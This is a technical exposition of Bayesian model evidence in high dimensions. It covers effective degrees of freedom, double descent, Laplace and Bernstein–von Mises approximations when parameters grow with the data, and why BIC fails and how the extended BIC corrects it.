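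In the running example, $\mathrm{df}$ is 488, so the 1,000 examples determine the equivalent of 488 of the 10,000 directions in parameter space. A fresh input depends on all 10,000 about equally, so the uncertainty about the signal there falls by only 5%, from 1 to 0.951.

Half of $\mathrm{df}$ is the slope of the complexity term against $\log s$. It is also $n$ times the amount by which the training loss, averaged over the posterior, exceeds its value at the posterior mean. The scale-dependent learning coefficient is the slope against $\log n$ instead:

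$$\lambda(n)=\frac n2\log(1+v).$$

In the toy model the two slopes were equal, because extra data and a stronger prior signal had the same effect. In regression they differ, since a larger $s$ increases the eigenvalues that are already there, while a new example can add one. Both tend to $p/2$ when $n$ is far above $p$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $s=1$:

| $p$ | $\lambda\log n$ | Complexity term | $\lambda$ | $\lambda(n)$ | $\mathrm{df}/2$ |
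|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 34.5 | 23.1 | 5 | 4.98 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 345 | 118 | 50 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 290 | 500 | 241 | 191 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 340 | 5,000 | 334 | 244 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.45 million | 347 | 500,000 | 346 | 250 |

*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) proposes another count, which divides the mutual information between parameters and data (here the average complexity term) by the $\frac12\log n$ that a regular parameter would contribute. For $p=10{,}000$ this gives 99 dimensions, compared with 488 effective degrees of freedom and $2\lambda(n)=668$. All three tend to $p$ as $n$ grows at fixed $p$, but they differ when parameters outnumber data, so "the effective dimension" is ambiguous there unless the count is specified.

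### The evidence across n = p

The complexity term does not change abruptly at $p=n$, but the test error of least squares rises steeply as $p$ approaches $n$ from below. With Gaussian inputs, unit noise and $p<n-1$, the average squared error on a fresh input exceeds the noise variance by $p/(n-p-1)$. At $n=1{,}000$ and $p=990$ this excess is 110, while predicting zero everywhere would give an excess of 1.

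When $p>n$, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Its excess error falls again as $p$ grows, to 1.01 at $p=10{,}000$. This rise and second fall is called double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak to variance and notes that, as features are added without limit, this estimator's error approaches that of predicting zero.

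Near $p=n$ some eigenvalues $x_i$ are very close to zero. Unpenalized least squares divides by them, so a little noise in the labels becomes a large error in the weights. Each of these eigenvalues adds almost nothing to the complexity term, because its contribution is $\frac12\log(1+sx_i)$. Ridge regression with the correct penalty $p/s$ avoids dividing by small eigenvalues, and its excess error $v$ rises smoothly from 0.62 at $p=n$ to 0.95 at $p=10{,}000$. The error peak near $p=n$ is therefore a result of bad tuning in this model.

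In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) show the peak by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine curve, using the shortest coefficient vector when there are more coefficients than points. The test error is lowest near degree 5, peaks near degree 20 and falls again beyond degree 30. They argue that this pattern is compatible with a Bayesian preference for simple models, because the prior over parameters within a large model can still lead to good predictions. That seems right, but they also write that the marginal likelihood always favors lower-dimensional models. They support this with BIC, which drops terms that can cancel most of its penalty in high dimensions.

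Hodgkinson and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in which the labels are noise of variance 1, unrelated to the inputs, and the model assumes a noise variance $\gamma$ below 1. For each number of features, they choose the ridge penalty that minimizes the free energy. They prove that the limiting free energy per example then falls steadily as the ratio of features to examples rises, with no peak at $p=n$.

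For $\gamma=0.1$, their formula and the Marchenko–Pastur law give the following values. The last column is the same ridge predictor's squared test error minus the noise variance.

| $p/n$ | Free energy per example | Excess test error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 4.43 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.09 |

The evidence improves throughout, while the test error rises and then falls. Choosing the penalty by evidence does not remove this peak in test error because the assumed noise variance is fixed at a tenth of the true one. The model therefore fits the remaining variance with the features, even though they predict nothing.

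With few features, the model cannot match the true distribution of the labels and fits badly. With very many features, $XX^\top/p$ is close to the identity matrix, so the supposed signal is nearly independent from one example to the next, just like noise. The model can then match the true distribution, which has a free energy of 1.42 per example. The evidence therefore improves because the model imitates noise better, and the model has not found any structure in the data.

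An experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Hodgkinson and colleagues took 30 features from a dataset of CT scans and found that appending columns of random numbers improved the evidence. Appending copies of the existing features or columns of zeros did not give the same steady improvement. They also found the predicted curves on several real datasets after rescaling the inputs to have identity covariance. Their theorem also covers some nonlinear Gaussian-process models, but in those the input dimension grows with $n$, and the number of parameters can be infinite.

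If the ridge penalty is fixed instead of chosen by evidence, the free energy can get worse as features are added. Hodgkinson and colleagues observe this with a weak penalty, equivalent to a prior signal variance of 100, when the labels have a variance of only 1. Whether the evidence favors a larger model therefore depends on the prior signal variance and the assumed noise as well as the number of features.

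A natural remedy is to estimate both variances. *Learning from a lot* (2017) describes how to do this by maximizing the evidence, which takes less computation than cross-validation. The ridge penalty is then the estimated noise variance divided by the estimated prior variance of a weight. Hu and Li's theorem supports this approach when there is a real signal, since the estimates of the signal-to-noise ratio and the noise variance converge to their true values. The fitted penalty then approaches the one that gives the smooth error curve $v$.

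### Rank-deficient regression

The regression model has been regular so far. Rao makes it singular by writing the signal as $x^\top Bw$, where $B$ is a matrix of rank $r$ below the number of weights $p$. Changes to $w$ in $p-r$ directions leave every prediction unchanged. The population loss is quadratic in the other $r$ directions, so $\lambda=r/2$. BIC's penalty counts all $p$ weights, so BIC should exceed the exact free energy by about $\frac{p-r}2\log n$.

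Rao tests this with six weights, ranks from 1 to 6 and sample sizes from 50 upward. For ranks 1 to 5, the excess of BIC over the exact free energy grows with $\log n$ at slopes of 2.50, 1.97, 1.49, 0.98 and 0.44, close to the predicted 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. With $r/2$ in place of $p/2$, the slopes are at most 0.07 in absolute value at every rank. Rao also compares two parametrizations of the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. Their exact log evidences differ by 0.23 nats, while their BIC scores differ by 7.95.

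These experiments confirm that the learning coefficient does not count redundant parameters. They do not test what happens when parameters outnumber data, because every run has at least eight examples per weight. The formula for $\det V$ covers that case. Suppose a regression has a million weights but rank 10,000, with the signal spread evenly over those 10,000 directions, $s=1$ and $n=1{,}000$. Then $V$ has the same distribution as in the running example, and the complexity term is again 340 nats. BIC gives 3.45 million and $\lambda\log n$ gives 34,539. Using the correct learning coefficient removes a factor of 100 due to redundancy. The remaining factor of about 100 comes from having only one example for every ten directions that carry signal, not from singularities.

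## How fast parameters can grow before Gaussian approximations fail

Ridge regression has an exactly Gaussian posterior for every $n$ and $p$, because its log-likelihood is quadratic in the weights. In most models the posterior only approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, and the evidence has no closed form, so statisticians use Laplace's approximation. Adding parameters makes both the Gaussian approximation to the posterior and the Laplace formula for the evidence less accurate, but they fail at different parameter counts. With 10,000 parameters and a million examples, a Gaussian centered at the posterior's peak can miss nearly all of the posterior's mass while a corrected Laplace formula still gives the log evidence to within a fraction of a nat.

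### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Take a regular model with $p$ fixed, and draw $n$ examples from it at a true parameter $w_0$. Suppose the prior density is continuous and positive near $w_0$. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, as $n\to\infty$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\text{posterior},\;\mathcal N\big(\hat w,\,(nJ)^{-1}\big)\Big)\to0\quad\text{in probability},$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $J$ is the Fisher information matrix at $w_0$. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The prior does not appear in the limit. Katsevich (2024), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, explains why statisticians care about the result: a region with 95% posterior probability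 also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets.

For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, with a uniform prior, the Gaussian approximation has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.145. The exact posterior is skewed, and its mean is 0.667, which is 0.23 standard deviations lower. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the gap is only 0.03 standard deviations. An error this small is harmless in one parameter, but total variation distance depends on the errors in all directions together, so small errors in thousands of directions can add up.

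### From p³ to p²

Subhashis Ghosal proved early versions of the theorem for growing $p$. Panov and Spokoiny (2014) report in *Finite Sample Bernstein* that he first required $p^4\log p/n\to0$ for linear regression, then relaxed this to $p^3/n\to0$ for exponential families, a class that includes Poisson and multinomial models. They proved that $p^3/n\to0$ is enough for independent data under general smoothness conditions.

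The cube comes from a worst-case estimate. Rescale the parameters so that the loss has unit curvature in every direction at its minimum. A typical posterior draw then lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{p/n}$ from the minimum. If the third derivative along any unit direction is at most $M$, the cubic term in the log posterior is at most

$$n\cdot\frac M6\Big(\frac pn\Big)^{3/2}=\frac M6\sqrt{\frac{p^3}{n}} .$$

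This estimate of the cubic term is small only if $p^3\ll n$. It is pessimistic because it treats every draw as if it pointed in the direction where the term is largest.

Katsevich gets a better bound by comparing gradients. Near its peak the posterior is strongly log-concave, so a log-Sobolev inequality applies. It bounds the total variation distance by roughly $\sqrt n$ times the typical difference between the gradient of the loss and the gradient of its quadratic approximation. That difference grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so it is at most of order $Mp/n$. For a convex loss the result is

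$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{Mp}{\sqrt{2n}}+\text{an exponentially small term},$$

and $p^2\ll n$ is enough if $M$ stays bounded. Earlier work had established the same condition for the maximum-likelihood estimate to be approximately Gaussian in exponential families, so Bayesian inference does not need more data after all.

The factor $M$ depends on the model and can grow with $p$. Katsevich proves that $M$ stays bounded in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. In a model that estimates the probabilities of $p+1$ categories, $M$ is one over the square root of the smallest probability. $M$ is then at least $\sqrt{p+1}$, so the bound again requires $n\gg p^3$.

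### A Poisson model that fails at the cube root of n

Panov and Spokoiny give an example in which the Gaussian limit fails when $p$ reaches $n^{1/3}$. They split $n$ observations into $p$ equal groups. Each observation is a Poisson count, and each group has its own unknown rate with an exponential prior. The target is $\theta$, the average of the $p$ log rates. All the true rates equal $v^*$.

A group with $Z$ events in total gives its rate a gamma posterior. The posterior mean of the log rate exceeds the maximum-likelihood estimate by about $1/(2Z)$, and its variance is about $1/Z$. Here $Z$ is close to $nv^*/p$. Averaging over $p$ groups divides the variance by $p$ but leaves the shift as it was, because every group shifts the same way. So $\theta$ has a posterior standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{nv^*}$ and a shift of $p/(2nv^*)$, which in standard deviations is

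$$\frac{p}{2\sqrt{nv^*}} .$$

Panov and Spokoiny set $v^*=1/p$, so events become rarer as groups are added and the shift is $\frac12\sqrt{p^3/n}$. They prove that, as long as $p$ stays well below $n^{3/8}$, the shift vanishes if $p^3/n\to0$, stays constant if $p^3/n$ does, and diverges if $p^3/n\to\infty$. They also simulated the model with $p=10{,}000$, which requires $10^{12}$ observations when $p^3=n$. Each group then has about 10,000 events, enough to determine its rate to within 1%, but the posterior for the average is still half a standard deviation too high.

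The failure at $n\approx p^3$ is compatible with the $p^2$ condition because most of the observations are zeros and carry little information. The shift depends on the number of events, $nv^*$, which is $n/p$ here. Failure begins when $p$ is near the square root of that number, or near $\sqrt n$ if $v^*$ is fixed. Katsevich's bound accounts for the scarcity of events through $M$, which is $\sqrt{p/v^*}$ in this model. With $v^*=1/p$, $M$ equals $p$, so the bound guarantees a Gaussian posterior only for $n\gg p^4$, a much larger sample than the $n\approx p^3$ at which failure occurs.

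Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to $v^{-1/2}$ for a Poisson rate, cancels the shift in the mean to first order, but the skewness of each group's posterior remains.

### A matching lower bound

Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, shows that $p^2\ll n$ is in general necessary for Laplace's Gaussian, which has its center at the posterior's peak and takes its covariance from the curvature there. The proof isolates the leading error. Let $S$ be the cubic Taylor term of the log posterior at the peak. Multiplying the Gaussian density by $1+S$ corrects for skewness, and

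$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|S|+\text{remainder},$$

where the expectation is under the Gaussian and the remainder is of order $p^2/n$ when the model's derivatives stay bounded. If the first term is of order $p/\sqrt n$, it dominates the remainder for small $p^2/n$, and no cleverer proof can remove it.

Katsevich proves that this happens in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector of length 1, using the population loss in place of a sample. Part of the error is a shift along the true weight vector. Uncertainty in the other $p-1$ directions adds noise to the predicted log-odds, which pulls the average predicted probability toward one half, and a slightly longer weight vector compensates. Numerically evaluating Katsevich's formula gives a shift of $0.40\,p/\sqrt n$ posterior standard deviations. For $p=10{,}000$, that is 0.4 standard deviations with 100 million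 examples and 4 with one million. At 4 standard deviations, the Gaussian and the posterior hardly overlap, even though the shift is only 1% of the true weight vector's length.

The Gaussian in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem has a slightly different covariance. Katsevich left open whether it also needs $p^2\ll n$, because the two errors are of the same size and could cancel. The Poisson model with a fixed rate settles one case, in which $\theta$ alone lies $p/(2\sqrt{nv^*})$ standard deviations from the maximum-likelihood center.

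### An expansion of the log evidence

A wrong Gaussian does not make the evidence unknowable. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, prove that Laplace's formula is the start of a series. Let $f$ be the loss, with a single minimum of positive curvature, and rescale the parameters so that the curvature is 1 in every direction. Then for any fixed $L\ge1$,

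$$\log Z_n=\text{Laplace's formula}+\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac{b_k}{n^k}+O\Big(\frac{p^{L+1}}{n^L}\Big),\qquad |b_k|\le C\,p^{k+1},$$

provided the remainder tends to zero. The theorem requires bounds that do not depend on $p$ on the derivatives of $f$ and of the log prior near the minimum, as well as mild growth of $f$ far away. If $p$ is smaller than about $\log n$, extra logarithms appear in the remainder. With a flat prior the first coefficient is

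$$b_1=\tfrac18\,|\nabla\Delta f|^2+\tfrac1{12}\,\|\nabla^3f\|_F^2-\tfrac18\,\Delta^2f,$$

where all derivatives are at the minimum, $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives over coordinates and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The first two terms measure skewness, and divided by $n$ they are exactly half the mean square of $S$. The third lowers the evidence when the loss rises faster than a quadratic and raises it when the loss rises more slowly.

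Take $p=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$. Laplace's formula alone corresponds to $L=1$, and its error is of order $p^2/n=100$ nats. One correction reduces the scale to $p^3/n^2=1$, and a second to $p^4/n^3=0.01$. These are orders of magnitude, and the constants depend on the model. In the quadratic toy model the error of Laplace's formula with the prior evaluated at the best parameter is

$$\frac p2\log\Big(1+\frac pn\Big)=\frac{p^2}{2n}-\frac{p^3}{4n^2}+\frac{p^4}{6n^3}-\cdots,$$

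a series of the same form, although the toy prior sharpens with $p$ in a way that the theorem's assumptions exclude. (Expanding around the peak of the posterior instead would make Laplace's formula exact there.) Katsevich and Katsevich work out the loss $f(x)=\frac12|x|^2+\frac1{24}|x|^4$, for which $b_1=-\frac{p^2}{24}-\frac p{12}$. The errors in nats for the two models are:

| Corrections | Error scale | Scale here | Toy model | Quartic loss |
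|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $p^2/n$ | 100 | 49.8 | 4.16 |
| 1 | $p^3/n^2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 2 | $p^4/n^3$ | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

For the logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, $b_1$ is about $0.26\,p^2$, so Laplace's formula is off by about 26 nats at this size. Katsevich and Katsevich also study logistic regression, but their assumptions for it do not allow $p$ to grow. They assume that the length of every input is below a constant and that the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix is above a positive constant. The average squared length is the sum of the $p$ eigenvalues, so these two assumptions together cap $p$. The population loss with Gaussian inputs avoids this problem because its derivatives along any unit direction stay bounded as $p$ grows.

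Whether an error of 26 or 50 nats matters depends on what the approximation is used for. In the toy model the complexity term is 23,076 nats, and Laplace's formula is accurate to 0.2%. But an error of 50 nats changes the evidence by a factor of $e^{50}$, more than enough to reverse a comparison between two models if their errors differ.

### Why the logarithm passes the p² barrier

Earlier expansions approximated the evidence itself and needed $p^2\ll n$. For the quartic loss, the ratio of the true evidence to Laplace's formula is about 0.0156 at this size. The first two terms of the ratio's direct expansion sum to $1-4.17=-3.17$, but the ratio can't be negative because the evidence is the integral of a positive function. Exponentiating the first correction instead gives $e^{-4.17}=0.0155$.

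When the evidence is a product of independent factors, $(1+a/n)^p$, expanding it directly gives terms close to $(pa/n)^k/k!$, which repeat the same first-order effect in every combination of coordinates. The logarithm, $p\log(1+a/n)$, avoids this repetition, and each further term in its expansion is smaller by a factor of $1/n$. Similarly, when coordinates interact, the $k$th coefficient is typically of order $p^{2k}$ in the expansion of the evidence and $p^{k+1}$ in the expansion of its logarithm. Physicists have long expanded the logarithm to calculate free energies, where it keeps only connected diagrams, but they usually had no bound on the remainder.

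Katsevich and Katsevich get that bound by changing variables. A polynomial substitution removes the cubic and higher terms of the loss up to order $2L+1$. The remainder is of order $n|t|^{2L+2}$ in the new variable $t$, which is $p^{L+1}/n^L$ at the typical distance $|t|\approx\sqrt{p/n}$. The substitution also multiplies the integrand by a Jacobian determinant, whose logarithm scales with $p$, while the loss scales with $n$. Each further substitution shrinks the non-quadratic part of this logarithm by a factor of $p/n$, until only a Gaussian integral is left.

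Applying the substitutions to Gaussian random draws gives samples whose distribution is within order $p^{L+1}/n^L$ of the posterior in total variation. So when $p$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, the posterior may not be close to a Gaussian, but it is still close to a known polynomial transformation of a Gaussian.

### The concentration threshold

The number of terms needed, $L$, depends on how close $p$ is to $n$. If $p=n^{a}$ with $a<1$, the remainder vanishes when $L$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$. For $a=\frac12$, two terms are enough, one of which is a correction. For $a=0.9$, ten terms are needed, including nine corrections that involve derivatives up to order 20. Even the second correction uses sixth derivatives, and a model with 10,000 parameters has $10^{24}$ of them, counting repeats. Such a calculation is practical only for models with special structure.

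At a fixed ratio $p/n$, the remainder is $p\,(p/n)^L$, which grows with $p$ for every $L$. This is the concentration threshold, where the posterior no longer shrinks toward its peak. Derivatives at one point cannot determine an integral over a region that stays large. The running example, with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, is well past this threshold.

Below the threshold, Laplace's formula is already right to leading order. Its error of order $p^2/n$ is only $p/n$ per parameter, which tends to zero. The learning coefficient of these models is $p/2$. Differentiating the expansion term by term suggests that the scale-dependent coefficient is

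$$\lambda(n)=\frac p2+\frac{b_1}{n}+\cdots,$$

so its relative error is also of order $p/n$. In the toy model at $n=1{,}000{,}000$ it is 4,950, against a limit of 5,000. For regular models, then, the learning coefficient gives the slope of the free energy accurately up to the concentration threshold, far beyond the point where the posterior stops being Gaussian. The total $\frac p2\log n$ is still 69,078 nats in this example, three times the true complexity term.

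### Effective dimension

Some posteriors are close to Gaussian even though $p$ is far above $n$, because the prior already fixes most of the parameters. In *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025) replace $p$ by an effective dimension. Let $V$ be minus the log posterior and $H$ its second-derivative matrix at the peak. For a suitable positive definite matrix $D$, scaled so that the largest eigenvalue of $H^{-1}D^2$ is 1, they prove

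$$\mathrm{TV}\le C\,\tau_3(D)\,p(D),\qquad p(D)=\mathrm{tr}\big(H^{-1}D^2\big).$$

Here $\tau_3(D)$ is the largest third derivative of $V$ near the peak, measured in directions $u$ with $|Du|=1$. It typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Setting $D^2=H$ gives $p(D)=p$ and recovers the bound of order $p/\sqrt n$. If $D^2$ is instead the part of $H$ that comes from the likelihood, $p(D)$ is, up to scaling, the effective degrees of freedom of ridge regression. A larger $D$ lowers $\tau_3(D)$ but raises $p(D)$, so one can choose $D$ to minimize their product.

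Katsevich and Spokoiny apply this to recovering a function from smoothed, noisy measurements, a simplified version of positron emission tomography. They write the function as a sum of $p$ components of increasing frequency. Smoothing suppresses fine detail, so the data carry information of order $n/k^{2\beta}$ about the $k$th coefficient, while the prior has precision $k^{2\gamma}$. The data therefore outweigh the prior only for $k$ below about $n^{1/(2\beta+2\gamma)}$. With $\beta=\gamma=1$ and a million measurements, the effective number of coefficients is about 35, whether $p$ is 1,000 or a billion. Under mild conditions on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, they obtain a total variation bound that is a negative power of $n$ and does not involve $p$.

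A prior that treats all directions alike does not help in this way. In the ridge regression with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, the data determined the equivalent of 488 directions, and the square of 488 is about 238,000, far more than the number of examples. That posterior is Gaussian only because the loss is quadratic. For a logistic model with similar inputs and prior, the bound would not guarantee that the posterior is close to Gaussian.

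### Minima without curvature

All of these theorems assume a unique peak with positive curvature in every direction. The two-weight network $y=abx+\text{noise}$ violates this assumption when the true output does not depend on $x$, because $K=a^2b^2$ then has no curvature at the origin. With a standard Gaussian prior on both weights and no sampling noise, minus the log posterior is $na^2b^2+\frac12(a^2+b^2)$, up to a constant. The posterior then has a single peak at the origin with unit curvature, but this curvature comes entirely from the prior and does not grow with $n$.

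Laplace's formula then gives a free energy of 0 for every $n$. The exact value is 2.51 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and grows like $\frac12\log n-\log\log n$, in agreement with Watanabe's theorem. The first correction makes the approximation much worse, because the fourth-derivative term in the formula for $b_1$, applied to the whole log posterior, adds $n$ nats to the free energy, or 1,000 nats at $n=1{,}000$. So even with two parameters, a positive definite second-derivative matrix at the peak does not guarantee an accurate expansion.

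Some singular models reduce to the regular case. In rank-deficient regression, the predictions depend on only $r$ combinations of the $p$ weights, so one can integrate out the other $p-r$ directions exactly and work with the prior on those $r$ combinations. The same step works for logistic regression. If the reduced problem satisfies the assumptions of Katsevich and Katsevich, their expansion holds with $r$ in place of $p$. The condition becomes $r/n\to0$, so $p$ can exceed $n$ by any amount.

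Neural networks usually have curved sets of optimal parameters. If the true output of the two-weight network is $cx$ with $c\ne0$, the optimal weights form the hyperbola $ab=c$, and the loss curves upward across it at every point. One can apply Laplace's approximation across the hyperbola at each point and then integrate along it. The curvature across it is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which can be as low as $4|c|$, so the approximation is accurate only when $nc^2$ is large. As $c$ approaches zero, the two branches meet at the origin, and the required sample size goes to infinity even though $p$ is still two.

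## Why BIC fails in high dimension and how it has been extended

An error in BIC's complexity penalty matters most when it changes which model is selected. This can happen in two opposite ways. If the number of parameters in a single model grows in proportion to the number of data points, the penalty is too large and BIC selects too small a model. If every model stays small but the number of candidate models grows, BIC selects too large a model because it does not account for how many candidates could fit the noise by chance.

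### Many group means

The first failure appears even when estimating averages. Take $p$ groups with $\alpha$ observations each, so $n=\alpha p$, and let each observation be its group's mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The small model sets every mean to zero, and the large model leaves all $p$ means free. If the true means have mean square $\tau^2$, fitting a mean to a group lowers the total training loss by $\frac12(1+\alpha\tau^2)$ on average. BIC adds a penalty of $\frac12\log n$ per group. As $p$ grows with $\alpha$ fixed, the gain per group stays the same but the penalty increases, so BIC selects the small model once $\log n$ exceeds $1+\alpha\tau^2$. For two observations per group and $\tau^2=1$, this happens at about $n=20$.

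The penalty should involve $\log\alpha$ instead of $\log n$, as in the quadratic toy model, because only $\alpha$ observations measure each mean. Here the correction comes from $\frac12\log\det J$, the term in Laplace's formula that BIC drops. An average observation carries information $1/p$ about each mean, so this term equals $-\frac p2\log p$.

Moreno, Girón and Casella (2010), in *Consistency of Objective Bayes Factors as the Model Dimension Grows*, credit Mervyn Stone with first noticing such a failure, in a special case, in 1979. They analyze it for linear regression in general, with a small model nested inside a larger one and unknown noise variance, and ask whether the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' evidences, is consistent. Consistency means that the ratio of the true model's evidence to the other's goes to infinity as data accumulate (Chib and Kuffner, 2016, *Bayes Factor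 Consistency*).

Let $\delta$ be the average squared signal that the small model misses, divided by the noise variance. If $p$ grows like $n^b$ with $b<1$, BIC chooses the true model, provided that $\delta$ stays above a fixed positive value when the larger model is true. In that case, the larger model improves the fit by $\frac n2\log(1+\delta)$, which outgrows the penalty $\frac p2\log n$. If $p$ is proportional to $n$, BIC eventually rejects the larger model even when it is true, however large $\delta$ is.

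To see how soon, let the small model have a negligible number of parameters. When the larger model is true, the ratio of its residual sum of squares to the small model's tends to $(1-1/\alpha)/(1+\delta)$, where the numerator comes from fitting noise and the denominator from fitting signal. The larger model's BIC minus the smaller model's is then about

$$\frac p2\log n-\frac n2\log\frac{1+\delta}{1-1/\alpha}.$$

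With $n=2p$ and $\delta=1$, the residual ratio is $\frac14$ and the difference is $\frac n4(\log n-\log16)$. BIC therefore selects the smaller model over the true one once $n$ exceeds about 16. At $n=1{,}000$, the true model improves the fit by 693 nats but incurs a penalty of 1,727, so its score is worse by 1,034 nats.

Many applied problems have this proportional growth. Moreno and colleagues list clustering, the search for multiple change points, spline regression and factorial experiments. In an experiment with three factors and a fixed number of repeats, a model with all interactions has a separate mean for every combination of levels, so $p/n$ stays constant as the number of levels grows. Without the three-way interaction, the model has only main effects and pairwise terms, so $p/n$ goes to zero as the number of levels of all three factors grows, and the problem disappears.

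### Bayes factors that keep the missing terms

An exact Bayes factor does not share BIC's approximation error, but its answer depends on the prior. Moreno and colleagues use intrinsic priors, which center the larger model's coefficients on the smaller model, with a spread comparable to the uncertainty left by about $p+1$ observations. When $p$ is proportional to $n$ and the small model grows more slowly, this Bayes factor still chooses the small model correctly. It chooses the larger model correctly if $\delta$ exceeds

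$$\delta^*(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha-1}{(\alpha+1)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}-1}-1,$$

which is 0.37 at $\alpha=2$. In the example with $n=1{,}000$, $p=500$ and $\delta=1$, their approximation gives a log Bayes factor of 72 nats in favor of the larger model.

Below the threshold, the Bayes factor converges to the wrong model. This seems to contradict Berger, Ghosh and Mukhopadhyay, who had found in 2003 that suitable Bayes factors are consistent for the group means whenever $\tau^2$ is positive. The group-means model shows why both results hold. If each mean has a Gaussian prior with variance $v$, the log Bayes factor per group tends to

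$$\frac12\Big[\frac{\alpha v}{1+\alpha v}(1+\alpha\tau^2)-\log(1+\alpha v)\Big].$$

This is positive when $v=\tau^2$, but it can be negative when $v$ is much larger than $\tau^2$, because the prior then puts most of its mass on means much larger than those in the data. Berger and coauthors put a prior on $v$ that extends down to zero, so some of its mass always lies near the true $\tau^2$. Moreno and colleagues attribute the different result to these arbitrarily small variances. They also quote a second theorem from the 2003 paper, for the case where $v$ is at least 1 and each group has one observation. The Bayes factor then fails to detect any $\tau^2$ below $2\log2-1\approx0.39$.

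These inconsistent Bayes factors are less troubling than BIC's failure. If the means come from a prior with variance $v$, $\tau^2$ approaches $v$ as groups are added, and the Bayes factor selects the correct model. It fails only for sets of means that are extremely unlikely under its prior. With thousands of groups, one can also estimate $v$ from the data, as in ridge regression.

A Bayes factor that agrees with BIC at fixed $p$ can disagree with it when $p$ grows. *Consistency of Bayes factor for nonnested model selection* (Wang and Maruyama, 2016) studies a Bayes factor based on Zellner's g-prior, which gives the coefficients a Gaussian prior with the same correlations as their least-squares estimates. With a particular distribution over the prior's scale, this Bayes factor has a closed form and is equivalent to BIC at fixed dimension. But when $p$ is proportional to $n$, its threshold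 is $\alpha^{1/(\alpha-1)}-1$. At $\alpha=2$ the threshold is exactly 1, so in the running comparison the g-prior favors neither model to leading order, while BIC favors the small model by 1,034 nats and the intrinsic prior favors the large one by 72.

| Samples per parameter | $n$ at which BIC turns against the true model ($\delta=1$) | Threshold $\delta$, intrinsic prior | Threshold $\delta$, g-prior |
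|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 16 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 98 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2,900 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 2.9 million | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The second column follows from setting the difference in BIC to zero, which gives $n=\big((1+\delta)\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)\big)^{\alpha}$. With 20 samples per parameter and a strong signal, BIC's inconsistency has no practical effect until the dataset is very large, but with two samples per parameter the effect is immediate. These formulas require $p<n$. At $p=n$ the larger model fits the data exactly and its residual is zero, so interpolating models need other criteria.

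### A million irrelevant covariates

Now suppose each candidate model is a regression on a few covariates chosen from a list of $p$. Suppose also that $n=1{,}000$ and the list has a million covariates, none of them related to the response. Adding one covariate to the empty model raises the maximized log-likelihood by about half the square of a standard normal variable. BIC selects the larger model if that square exceeds $\log n=6.9$, which has probability 0.0086. About 8,600 irrelevant covariates would therefore each produce a model with a better BIC than the empty model.

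The false acceptance rate here is below 1%, which is reasonable for a single pairwise comparison. Chib and Kuffner distinguish pairwise Bayes factor consistency from model selection consistency, in which the posterior probability of the true model among all candidates tends to one. Bayes factor consistency implies model selection consistency when the dimension is fixed, but not necessarily when the number of candidates grows.

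BIC approximates the posterior ranking only if all models have the same prior probability. Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, explain that this apparently neutral choice favors large models, because there are many more of them. With a million covariates, there are about 500,000 times as many pairs as single covariates, so a uniform prior gives two-covariate models about 500,000 times the total probability of one-covariate models.

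In 2008 Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed a prior that corrects for this. Gohain and Jansson (2022), in *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models*, derive the resulting criterion from the posterior over models. Let $J$ be a set of $|J|$ covariates, and give it prior probability proportional to $\binom p{|J|}^{-\gamma}$. By Bayes' rule, minus the log posterior probability of $J$ is its free energy minus its log prior probability, up to a constant shared by all models. Replacing the free energy by BIC gives the extended BIC,

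$$\mathrm{EBIC}_\gamma(J)=nL_n(\hat w_J)+\frac{|J|}2\log n+\gamma\log\binom p{|J|}.$$

For small models, the last term is close to $\gamma|J|\log p$. Setting $\gamma=0$ recovers BIC. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives each model size the same total prior probability, split equally among the models of that size.

For one covariate and $\gamma=1$, the squared normal number must now exceed $\log n+2\log p=34.5$. The expected number of false acceptances among the million covariates drops from 8,600 to about 0.004. But a real covariate must now explain about 3.4% of the variance to be accepted on its own, compared with 0.7% under BIC.

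The same calculation shows how large $\gamma$ needs to be. The probability that an irrelevant covariate passes is about $n^{-1/2}p^{-\gamma}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the expected number that pass is $p^{1-\gamma}n^{-1/2}$. If $p=n^\kappa$, this goes to zero when

$$\gamma>1-\frac1{2\kappa}.$$

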